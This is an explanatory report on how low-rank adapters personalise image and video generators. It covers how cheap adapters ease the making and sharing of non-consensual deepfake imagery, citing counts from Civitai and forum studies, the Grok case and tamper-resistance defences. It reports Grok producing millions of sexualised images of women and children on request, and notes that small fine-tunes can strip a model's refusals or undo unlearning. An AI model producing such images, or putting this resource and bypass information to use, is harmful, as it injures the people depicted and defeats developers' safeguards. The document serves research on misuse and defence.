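A model trained on only a handful of pictures can easily learn other features of those pictures along with the subject. Ruiz and colleagues found that DreamBooth sometimes reproduced its training pictures, especially when the prompt described a similar setting. It could also tie the subject's appearance to its surroundings, so that a backpack changed colour with the background.

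A smaller adapter doesn't prevent a model from copying its training images when there are very few of them. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) tested full fine-tuning, attention-only fine-tuning, LoRA and SVDiff, which trains only the singular values of each matrix. With 10 microscope images, all four tended to copy. With 50, LoRA and SVDiff began to produce new images, while the other two still struggled. Microscope images are unlike photographs of pets, but personalisation normally uses fewer than 10 images. With larger datasets, LoRA seems to copy fairly little. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) had to repeat chosen images many times in the training data to study memorisation, because it is relatively weak in normal training.

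Bleeding happens when a new subject changes how the model draws other things. Kumari and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion the word "moongate", a circular garden gate. The prompt "photo of a moon" then produced pictures that looked like moongates. Adding 200 real images with captions similar to the training prompt to the training data largely fixed this.

Fine-tuning an image generator on a new subject can change how it handles other words, because cross-attention applies the same key and value matrices to every word in the prompt. A LoRA update BA leaves a word's keys and values unchanged only if BAx is zero for that word's vector x, and training on five pictures of one dog does little to ensure this for thousands of other words. *AlignIT* (2024) avoids the problem when the model runs by taking the keys and values for the new subject from the personalised model and those for all the other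 words from the original.

Bleeding may be less of a problem in generators that work token by token. Sun and colleagues' model could still draw varied dogs after it had learned a particular one, even without extra pictures of other dogs.

### Combining adapters

Because LoRA updates add to the weights, it is tempting to download one adapter for a subject and another for a style and add both:

W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

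The sum, shown here without scaling factors, is easy to compute, but neither adapter was trained to work with the other. They may shift the same word in different directions, and in later layers each receives activations that the other has changed.

Even learning two subjects together is difficult. Kumari and colleagues trained DreamBooth on a cat and a wooden pot together, and in one set of four images the cat was missing from three. They also combined two finished Custom Diffusion models by calculating, in about two seconds, a single set of matrices that produces the same outputs for each new subject's words as that subject's own model, while changing the results for about a thousand ordinary captions as little as possible. The combined model worked nearly as well as one trained on both subjects together, but neither could reliably draw a cat and a dog in one scene, or a teddy bear with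 a toy tortoise. The original model also had trouble with similar pairs, so adapters aren't the only cause.

Newer methods intervene while the image is being generated. At each denoising step, *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) estimates the finished image, compares the estimate with a reference image, and uses the difference to guide the next step. *FreeLoRA* (2025) combines separately trained subject adapters without training them together. It also lists scores for older methods, including a DINO score of only 0.430 for DreamBooth with several subjects. Part of the drop from 0.668 is unavoidable, since adding a chair to an image of a dog makes it less similar to a photograph of the dog alone.

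### Appearance and motion in video

Many video generators apply the same process to a stack of frames, denoising them together with attention across time as well as between regions. An adapter can therefore teach them both appearance and movement. It can learn what a particular toy looks like from still pictures, but it needs video clips to learn a movement, such as a camera circling a table or a dog shaking off water.

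A video clip shows both appearance and motion, so an adapter trained on a dog's jump may also learn what the dog looks like. MotionDirector, a method from 2023, separates the two by training one LoRA adapter on single frames and another on how the frames change. The user can then keep only the motion adapter and apply the jump to a different animal. AnimateDiff, from the same year, adds motion layers to a frozen image generator and uses LoRA adapters for camera movements such as zooming.

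The usual likeness scores are weak evidence of whether an adapter has learned a movement. For example, shuffling the frames of a clip doesn't change the DINO score averaged over them.

Adapters save even more memory here in absolute terms, because the base models are large. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) identified ten popular families of open-weight video generators, including Wan 2.x, which has a 14-billion-parameter version. By the same arithmetic as for language models, full fine-tuning of that version would take 224 GB before activations, while an adapter would need little more than the 28 GB for the frozen weights. However, a video clip contains many more tokens than a still image, so its activations take more memory.

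### Generators that need only a reference picture

Some generators can personalise an image without training on the subject. The user supplies a photograph with the prompt, and the network uses both to generate the image. Early versions used an encoder, a separate network that turns the photograph into numbers the generator can use. IP-Adapter is itself a small module added to a frozen generator, but its developers trained it once, for all subjects. *FreeCustom* (2024) combines several reference subjects in one image without additional training.

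Methods that need no training per subject used to lose some likeness. In results that Sun and colleagues collected, BLIP-Diffusion scored 0.594 on DINO from reference pictures alone and 0.670 after fine-tuning on the subject, with almost the same prompt agreement. *Preserve and Personalize* found that BLIP-Diffusion and IP-Adapter kept a subject's overall structure but often missed its distinctive details. But *FreeLoRA* lists a DINO score of 0.711 for Subject-Diffusion, which also needs no training per subject. That is higher than DreamBooth's 0.668.

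Since 2025, general image-editing models have made this approach much easier to use. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext all accept a picture and a written instruction, such as "put this mug on a beach". Someone with a few pictures of one mug may have little reason to train anything. An adapter still makes sense for a drawing style that takes dozens of examples to convey, a movement that no still picture can show, or a subject to be generated hundreds of times without supplying the references each time.

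## Why do cheap adapters make generators for abuse easier to build?

An adapter can teach an image generator what a particular mug or a particular person looks like. If the base model can draw realistic nudity, people may be able to use the adapted model to make non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. (People call realistic fakes of real people deepfakes, whether or not they are sexual.) Similarly, fine-tuning can cheaply weaken an open-weight language model's refusals, but most published counts are of image models.

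Anyone who wants to build such a generator needs pictures of the person, a computer that can train the model, some skill, and somewhere to keep and share the result. Compared with full fine-tuning, adapters mainly lower the hardware requirements and make the result easier to store and share. One consumer graphics card is enough to train an adapter, and the finished file is small enough to share like a photograph. Adapters do much less to reduce the need for pictures and skill, and they are useless without a base model that somebody else has already paid to train.

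The most widely quoted figures come from Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), who say in *Deepfakes on Demand* that a deepfake adapter needs as few as 20 pictures, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They took the number of pictures from uploaders' descriptions of their own models and from guidance on a hosting site, and the memory and time from an online tutorial that advertised how quick the process was. They didn't check the figures by training an adapter themselves. The figures are plausible, since researchers have trained adapters for pets and household objects with similar resources. But they describe a good case and leave out failed attempts and the time it takes to collect the pictures.

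### Examples

Adapters do little to reduce the number of pictures needed, since DreamBooth needed even fewer when it trained every weight of the image network. A few examples are enough because the base model has already learned from an enormous number of images what faces and bodies look like. The new pictures only have to show what is particular to one person.

More pictures may help, and some of the most popular models that Hawkins and colleagues looked at were reportedly trained on around 200. But 200 is not many for people who regularly post photographs of themselves, including many who aren't famous. Of the models in the study tagged "celebrity", 1,165 were also tagged for Instagram and 504 for YouTube. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

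Some uploaders state in their model descriptions that the training pictures came from the social-media accounts of the person depicted. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 16 such models in a survey of harmful image models on eight hosting sites.

### Computing

Adapters reduce memory use more than any other requirement. Before counting activations, a 24 GB card can hold a generator of about 1.5 billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or one nearly eight times as large with an adapter. Adapters therefore let someone at home customise base models that would otherwise need data-centre hardware, and larger models tend to produce more convincing pictures.

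The 15-minute training time is short mainly because there are so few pictures of the subject to learn from. Adapters save too little arithmetic to turn a long job into a short one, and full fine-tuning on one subject can also be quick.

Training at home also removes a possible check, because no training service sees the pictures or can refuse the job. People without a suitable graphics card can still pay a service, and Civitai's 2024 prices were low enough not to be an obstacle. They then depend on the service checking poorly or not at all.

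None of this touches the largest computing bill, for pretraining, which the developer of the base model has already paid.

### Skill

Training has become simpler to understand mainly because of programs with graphical interfaces, rather than adapters. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes how these programs let people personalise image models without advanced technical skills. Such programs could in principle run full fine-tuning just as well.

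Software now also writes the captions for training pictures, which was the most tedious part of the work. Wagner and Cetinic, of the University of Zurich, identified the captioning system behind about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. Over 70% of the adapters matched the vocabulary of an anime image board, which has many sexually explicit labels and comparatively few for subjects such as nature. Among the models of real people, 42.6% included labels from it. An adapter of a real person may therefore contain sexual labels that its maker did not write.

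Only the person who trains an adapter needs the skill to do it. Everyone else just has to download it and write prompts, which also makes it worth paying for. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 public requests posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025, in which users offered a reward for something they wanted made. Of these, 2,984 were for a LoRA, about twice as many as were for finished images. The average payment was $6.00 for requests involving adult material and $5.30 for the others, although some buyers seem to have paid more in private.

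Ghosh and colleagues confirmed that 323 of the requests were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women and 31 men. Only 24 openly involved adult material. The researchers could see what people asked for but not how they used it, so 24 isn't a reliable count of the buyers who wanted sexual images. As they point out, a LoRA is a reusable tool. Unlike someone who buys a single picture, the buyer of an adapter can make any number of pictures and pass the adapter on.

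Many people in communities that share abusive images seem to want to generate the images themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied an anonymous forum where users make and share non-consensual sexual images, and found that 75% of requests for resources were for tools to generate images independently. The most influential users shared LoRAs more often than any other resource, including complete models.

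### Storage and distribution

An adapter's small file size matters much more for a large collection than for a single model. Hawkins and colleagues counted 27,549 celebrity models with a LoRA tag. These would fill about 83 terabytes at 3 GB each, the size of an original DreamBooth model, but only about 690 GB at 25 MB each, a typical size for a small LoRA. An ordinary hard drive could hold that much. Actual file sizes vary, but this is roughly why a volunteer can copy an entire catalogue before a site deletes it.

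The recipient has to download the base model only once. Thousands of adapters may then work with it, because their makers mostly build on the same few generators. Of the 22,135 harmful models in Wang and colleagues' survey that named their base model, 79% used one from just three families. Kamachee and colleagues found a similar pattern in video, where sexual AI content comes disproportionately from a small number of open models.

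A moderator can check a photograph by looking at it, but an adapter is a file of numbers whose effect appears only when someone runs it with a base model. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) notes that users can combine adapters and circulate them widely before anyone has inspected an output. Hosting sites mostly rely on the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures, and according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), uploaders may not accurately disclose what an adapter can do. An adapter whose page shows only ordinary portraits may also be able to generate abusive images when someone runs it on their own computer.

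Copies also spread without the original maker's help. Wang and colleagues found that hosting sites themselves had copied 40.76% of the harmful models from other sites. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, the news site 404 Media checked a list of deleted models supplied by Wagner and Cetinic. It found that users had put more than 5,000 of them on another site, under names that did not indicate whom they depicted.

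*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the fine-tuned models shared within one abusive online community. It found that 864 of these models (59.6%) were LoRAs of specific people, and concluded that deleting a harmful model after its release is difficult in practice. Wagner and Cetinic agree that nobody can fully recall a released model, since copies remain on users' machines and in private channels. This is also true of large models, but many more people have a reason to keep a copy of a small file.

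### How "Deepfakes on Demand" counted

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute presented the best-known count in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Their study has three parts.

For the first, they collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439 such models between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, with about 14.9 million downloads in total, or 433 each on average. Of these models, 80% were tagged as LoRAs.

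For the second part, they read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families of open-weight generators, on Civitai and one other large site, to find those meant to depict an identifiable person. They left out rarely used models, and on Civitai they considered only LoRAs. They labelled 2,083 models as deepfake models by hand, and 96% of these targeted women. On Civitai, models of women accounted for over 98% of deepfake model downloads. The third part compares the sites' rules and gathers the cost figures.

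Almost half of the people who had uploaded a celebrity model had uploaded only one (1,397 out of 2,804). This fits the idea that adapters need so few resources that someone can make one on a whim, or out of interest in one particular person. But those 1,397 models are only 4% of the total. Most of the models came from people who had uploaded several, and one account had uploaded 975. Adapters make this easier too, since making hundreds of fully fine-tuned generators as a hobby would take far more hardware and storage.

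The headline figure's main weakness is that it depends on a tag, which uploaders could leave off a model of a real person or put on something else. The tag also doesn't mean that a model is for sexual images. About 14.5% of the celebrity models also had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Sexual intent was probably more common than these numbers suggest. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people without clearly prohibiting the models themselves, so uploaders had good reason not to mention a sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, for ethical reasons, so we can't tell from their study how many of the models would produce convincing sexual pictures.

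Downloads are an equally rough measure of harm, since one download might lead to thousands of images or to none. The study also covers only public models, so it misses those that people train and keep private. That gap is probably serious for victims who aren't famous, because an adapter of a classmate or a former partner has little audience on a public site. Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google sells access to closed image generators that compete with the open ones studied. However, the method is simple enough for others to check.

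### Other counts

Wagner and Cetinic provide a nearly independent check on the count by Hawkins and colleagues. They downloaded the records of 231,252 models on Civitai, covering November 2022 to December 2024. Only 9,948 could generate images by themselves, and the other 221,304 were adapters of various kinds. They identified models that imitate a real person by a flag in the site's records, rather than by a tag the uploader chose. The flag was on 33,804 adapters, or 15.27%, which is within 2% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues found. The two studies cover largely the same models, so the figures confirm each other and shouldn't be added together.

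They also tried to identify these people by extracting names from the file names and asking three language models who each person was. They kept a result only if at least two of the three agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. After grouping models of the same person, they had 8,243 individuals. The most common profession for both women and men was acting, followed by adult performer for women and public figure for men. A language model can recognise only people with some public record, so this method would miss most private individuals.

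Later counts look quite different.

| Source | What it counted | Where | Latest data | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models with a "celebrity" tag | Civitai | December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Adapters with a real-person flag | Civitai | January 2025 | 33,804 |
| 404 Media, from Wagner and Cetinic's data | Models of real people that the site removed | Civitai | After May 2025 | At least 50,000 |
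| Wang and colleagues | Models that openly advertise a real person's likeness | Eight sites | May 2026 | 935 |

The number of removed models is much higher than either earlier count, partly because users kept uploading more. They uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone, and at that rate they would have added around 10,000 more before the ban. The rest may be models that had neither the tag nor the flag, which both earlier studies would have missed.

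The last row's 935 is not directly comparable with the figure of 50,000. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords, such as terms for nudity and weapons, and kept only models whose own pages advertised a use that at least one major site restricts. Their search could miss a model whose page showed only a person's name and a few innocent portraits. By 2026, uploaders also had more reason to disguise what they were sharing. Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound, even though they counted copies on different sites separately.

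Their survey is more useful for showing what form harmful models take. They found 23,947, most of them for sexual content and many for copying fictional characters. Of these, 22,806 (95%) were LoRAs and the rest were complete models.

Counting may become even harder if it still depends on what uploaders write. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which studies how to recognise adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, examined 63,288 adapters on one large hosting site. Fewer than a quarter had detailed training records available.

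## How much of the abuse depends on adapters?

The large number of shared adapters is evidence that people find them useful, but it doesn't measure how much abuse there would be without them. Since 2022, image generators have also improved greatly, graphical programs have made them easier to run, and newer models can edit any photograph a user supplies. Any of these changes could have increased the amount of non-consensual intimate imagery.

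### The case for adapters

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022, and DreamBooth became available within weeks, so the timing of the abuse doesn't show how much each contributed. Kamachee and colleagues hold developers and hosting sites largely responsible for the misuse that followed, but they describe easy-to-use software, including DreamBooth, as the final breakthrough that made it widespread. Early misuse mostly depicted celebrities, and personalisation extended it to anyone with a few photographs online.

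*From Celebrities to Anyone*, the June 2026 study of an anonymous forum where users request sexual images of real people, has more specific evidence. The researchers used a commercial detector to estimate which generator had made each image. One open-weight generator, the base for many of the adapters shared there, accounted for 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of private people, most likely because people who wanted a celebrity chose the generator with ready-made adapters. Videos did not show this pattern. The most common video generator accounted for 61.0% of the celebrity videos and 70.7% of the others, probably because a single photograph can replace an adapter trained on that person.

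Most of the openly sexual models shared on the forum were LoRAs of specific people, almost all of them famous women. The other 587 were designed to generate a particular kind of scene or type of person. These models don't add anyone's likeness, so people can use the same file against any number of victims.

### Abuse before adapters

Sexual deepfakes were already common before people could adapt an image generator at home. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a Reddit community that used face-swapping software on pictures of celebrities in 2017. It had over 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. An undressing app from 2019 had more than 95,000 active users. It couldn't produce images of men, because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

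Face-swapping also produced abuse on a large scale. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that one of the largest sites for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023. The software took considerable skill to use, so relatively few people could make such videos. Adapters and better base models have since made much of that skill unnecessary.

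The demand is older still. According to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), people were already posting requests on the same forum when others fulfilled them with Photoshop. There is also no sign that demand fell after the US Congress passed a law in 2025 requiring sites to remove reported images. The paper found that the forum then received about 3,300 more posts than expected, though chance could explain the increase (p = 0.10), and the large video site closed at around the same time, which may have sent users to the forum.

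### Which video generators people use

If cheap fine-tuning were the only factor, each open-weight generator's share of sexual content should roughly match its general popularity. Kamachee and colleagues tested something close to this for video. In October 2025, they took general-purpose video generators on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and grouped them into ten families. They then searched for each family's name in three ordinary and three sexual Reddit communities, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For each source, they compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the ordinary ones.

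A few families dominated the sexual results. On Reddit, two families accounted for 86% of the sexual results but only 40% of the ordinary ones. Among models on Civitai and the archive site, one family accounted for 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the ordinary ones. The same family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but it also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos, so its general popularity explains nearly all of its share of the sexual ones.

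These counts are indirect. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues didn't search for abusive images. They assumed that a generator's use for sexual content in general tracks its use for abuse. A search for a short name can also return unrelated posts.

It is hard to say why some families are so much more popular for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues blame weak safeguards, but the developers published very little about theirs, and only one of the ten replied to a request for details. The developer of the most widely used family did say it had filtered sexual material out of its training data. The filter may have been poor. Or it may have worked reasonably well and adapters restored what it removed, since Civitai hosts thousands of adapters for making sexual video. In that case, adapters would matter a great deal.

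### Two versions of Stable Diffusion

Image generators offer a better test, because Stability AI released one version of Stable Diffusion trained on weakly filtered data (1.0, in August 2022) and another trained on data from which it had tried to remove adult content (2.0, that November). Anyone could download and adapt either version at home. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models and images on Civitai that used each.

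| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Sexual models for each ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary models, calculated from the rows above | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 81 |
| Results for three sexual search terms | at least 179,345 | 128 | about 1,400 |

Adapters were available for both versions, so they can't by themselves explain why Stable Diffusion 1.x had 199 times as many sexual models as 2.x. The filter doesn't necessarily explain it either. Stable Diffusion 1.x also had about 81 times as many ordinary models, so most of the difference is associated with its greater popularity. If 2.x had been equally popular and its proportion of sexual models had stayed the same, it would have had about 15,000 of them instead of 186, still fewer than half as many as 1.x.

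But 2.0's popularity depended partly on the filter. Some Reddit users wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't make sexual content. Others complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which would have put off people with no interest in sexual images. Version 1.x also had a three-month head start, and people had already begun building on it. The filter therefore probably reduced the number of sexual models by a factor of between 2.5 and 199.

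Even that range comes from a period when the unfiltered version was still available. People who wanted sexual images had little reason to spend time adapting 2.x when 1.x already worked. If every open-weight generator had been filtered, more people might have made the effort, and the 186 sexual models show that it was possible. The comparison is good evidence that people prefer a base model that already has the ability they want, but weaker evidence of how much abuse a filter would prevent if no such model were available.

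### Editing a single photograph

Many newer generators can edit a supplied photograph, so a user doesn't have to train them on a particular person's appearance. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested editors of this kind on Hugging Face, which hosts free demos that let anyone run a model in a web browser. They prompted each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing demos in June 2026 to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. The researchers did no fine-tuning and didn't try to get around any safeguards.

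Popular demos that produce images or video added little protection. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model review the demos' code. Only 3% showed any sign of checking what they produced, and none checked what users submitted. Hugging Face's own policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent.

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing demos that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. A minor was the target in 6.7% of the sexual requests. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person.

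Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for such tools, because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. The figure could be too high for image editors in general, since people may turn to free demos with no checks when better-known editors refuse their requests. Some users may also have reworded and resubmitted requests after seeing the error message. To protect privacy, the researchers kept no information about users, so the requests could have come from a thousand people or a few dozen. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

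Commercial undressing services are just as easy to use, and they require no graphics card or knowledge of how to train a model. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimates that these services may earn up to $36 million a year. Some charge as little as six cents per image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions schools where pupils have used such apps on their classmates, mostly girls.

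That doesn't rule out adapters further up the supply chain. Kamachee and colleagues describe some people modifying open-weight models and others building undressing apps on the modified versions. Wang and colleagues found two companies that together let other software use 3,930 harmful image models over the internet. One person's adapter could serve many users who have never heard of adapters. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say whether anyone had fine-tuned the seven editors that complied.

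Counts of adapters are also a poor guide to this kind of abuse. Wang and colleagues' survey left out models made only for editing images, so it doesn't measure how often photo editors depend on adapters.

### Grok

The largest documented case involved a generator whose weights the public couldn't download. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter other people's photographs. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

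Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They analysed 525,000 of the images for the *New York Times* and estimated that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted just over 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children.

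The second estimate is higher partly because it covers more people and a slightly longer period. It comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, 65% of which the group classed as sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Other counts are similar in size. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. A researcher cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 in total. Many of the pictures showed people in swimwear or underwear, not nude, so these totals aren't directly comparable with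 counts of explicit videos.

Users couldn't train an adapter for Grok and didn't need one to make abusive images. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The number of images dropped considerably when X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. Publicity and ease of access changed the amount of abuse within days. X later blocked requests for revealing images of real people on its public account, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

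Closed weights don't prevent abuse if the company running the model allows it. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that xAI had removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, and cites a report that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By contrast, Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people. OpenAI kept the weights of that 2022 generator closed, filtered its training data and checked both requests and results. DALL-E 2 was also much less capable than current editors, so its safeguards may not be the only reason.

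### From celebrities to private people

The forum study suggests that private people are now the main targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos posted over 41 days in early 2026. Private people were the targets in 55.8% of them overall and in 60.3% of the videos. Requests for private people outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. In the earlier research that the study uses for comparison, private people made up 4.7% of targets.

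Some of this shift probably comes from studying a different kind of site. Earlier work looked at a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, while the forum lets users ask for anyone. The classification is also uncertain. The researchers used an AI system to recognise celebrities, including influencers with more than 10,000 followers. It was right for 88% of 100 test images, and a 12% error rate matters when the two groups are this close in size. They added a second check to stop the system from mistaking ordinary people for celebrities, but this may have led it to count some minor celebrities as private people.

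Even so, nearly all the sexual adapters of specific people shared on the forum depicted celebrities, while most of the forum's images and videos depicted private people. Some users may have trained adapters of people they knew and kept them private. But the study found that one photograph is now enough to make a sexual image or video of someone, so many users would have had no reason to train an adapter.

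### Where an adapter makes the difference

Adapters matter most when the base model can do nearly everything the abuser wants and lacks only a particular person, style or kind of scene, because the adapter then has little to learn. They suit someone who wants to make many pictures of one celebrity in different settings, since one training run is enough for all of them. They can also give some ability to make sexual images to a generator that draws people well but was trained on few such images.

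When someone wants to undress a person in an existing photograph, an adapter of that person adds little, because the photograph already supplies the likeness. It matters more whether an editing model can make the change and isn't blocked from doing so. If the popular editors started blocking such requests, people who now use them might go back to open-weight models and adapters, as long as those remained easy to get.

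Language models raise a different problem, because some misuse requires expert knowledge. A small adapter can weaken a model's refusals, since the model already has the relevant knowledge. Teaching it a difficult technical subject is harder, because LoRA sometimes learns new material less well than full fine-tuning does. The evidence comes from programming, mathematics and customer service, so we can only infer that the same limits apply to dangerous subjects. A larger adapter might narrow the gap, but someone would still have to collect accurate training material, and anyone able to do that probably needs less help from the model.

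## Can harmful adaptation be made difficult again?

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, nobody else controls what they train it on, so a developer who wants to prevent harmful adaptation must act before release. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model. The realistic aim is to make this so laborious that fewer people manage it.

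Researchers usually measure a model's resistance by how many training steps it takes to bring back an unwanted ability. But Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that forces people to find scarce training data could be a bigger obstacle than one that only makes them train for longer.

### Leaving harmful material out of pretraining

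The most thorough option is to keep harmful material out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to exclude biology that might help someone make a weapon. To test the models' knowledge of it safely, they used a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

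A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. It flagged about 8.4% of the main pretraining text, and all the filtered models were trained without that text. For the last phase of training, one version dropped every flagged document, while another used a small classifier to put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

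On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, with no measurable loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology that had been filtered out, using full fine-tuning in some runs and LoRA in others. The models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after pretraining.

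Those runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the training text is a more serious obstacle. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering also has drawbacks. The developer has to decide on it before pretraining, and the filter removes many harmless documents. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a question, and no defence in the study withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for attitudes. Models that other researchers pretrained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

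The more recent *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the main result. It reports that changing how the weights of O'Brien's unfiltered model were parameterised took few resources and gave the model the same apparent resistance. Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. LoRA and PiSSA are a mild example, since both start out identical to the base model but need different learning rates. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once parameterisation is accounted for. A filtered model would still have less knowledge at release, but slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

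It is also unclear how far the results from language models apply to image models. Kamachee and colleagues say that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to fine-tuning. Experience with Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests that filtering can discourage people, but it doesn't show how much work it takes to undo the filtering.

### Removing an ability after training

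A developer who has already pretrained a model can try unlearning, which means training it further to fail on an unwanted subject but otherwise work as before. This takes far less compute than pretraining again, but it tends to hide an ability instead of deleting it. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone the best ordinary unlearning methods.

Some methods are designed to be more robust, and their developers often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The longer-lasting defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

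Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, itself uses LoRA. It trains adapters that push the model's activations on harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original, while keeping those on harmless text unchanged. Before any tampering, this suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, whereas the filtered models' scores didn't change. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also stopped models from using harmful information in a supplied document, so using both methods together gave better protection than either alone.

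Image generators have the same weakness. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data could make a model nearly as harmful as it was before unlearning. Someone who adapts such a model to their own drawings may restore the unwanted ability without meaning to.

### Training a model to resist

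Another approach is to prepare the model so that later training on a harmful subject is less effective. IMMA, an early method of this kind for images, made the model a poor starting point for learning the subject, but also made it worse at learning everything else. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) looked for a better compromise using Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Their method alternates between two kinds of training step. One uses safe pictures and the normal denoising loss, so the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The other uses harmful pictures, changes only the cross-attention layers, and minimises

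loss = −(error on the harmful pictures) + β × (distance of the activations from random noise)

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the model gets worse at drawing the harmful subject. But the early layers may still hold a good description of the subject that later training can use. The second part of the loss is meant to destroy that description by making the activations look like noise. The constant β balances the two parts.

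Abdalla and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model on sexual images and checked it after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. It kept producing noise or failed pictures, though it could still learn harmless subjects. A model whose ability to make sexual images had only been erased recovered it quickly. In a separate test, a LoRA adapter also failed to restore what the method had removed. For comparison, Sun and colleagues needed only 100–170 steps to teach their generator a new subject with LoRA.

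The protection was less complete for art styles. The model produced nothing like a Van Gogh until about step 600. After that it began to copy its training pictures, but it still couldn't generate a cat in Van Gogh's style.

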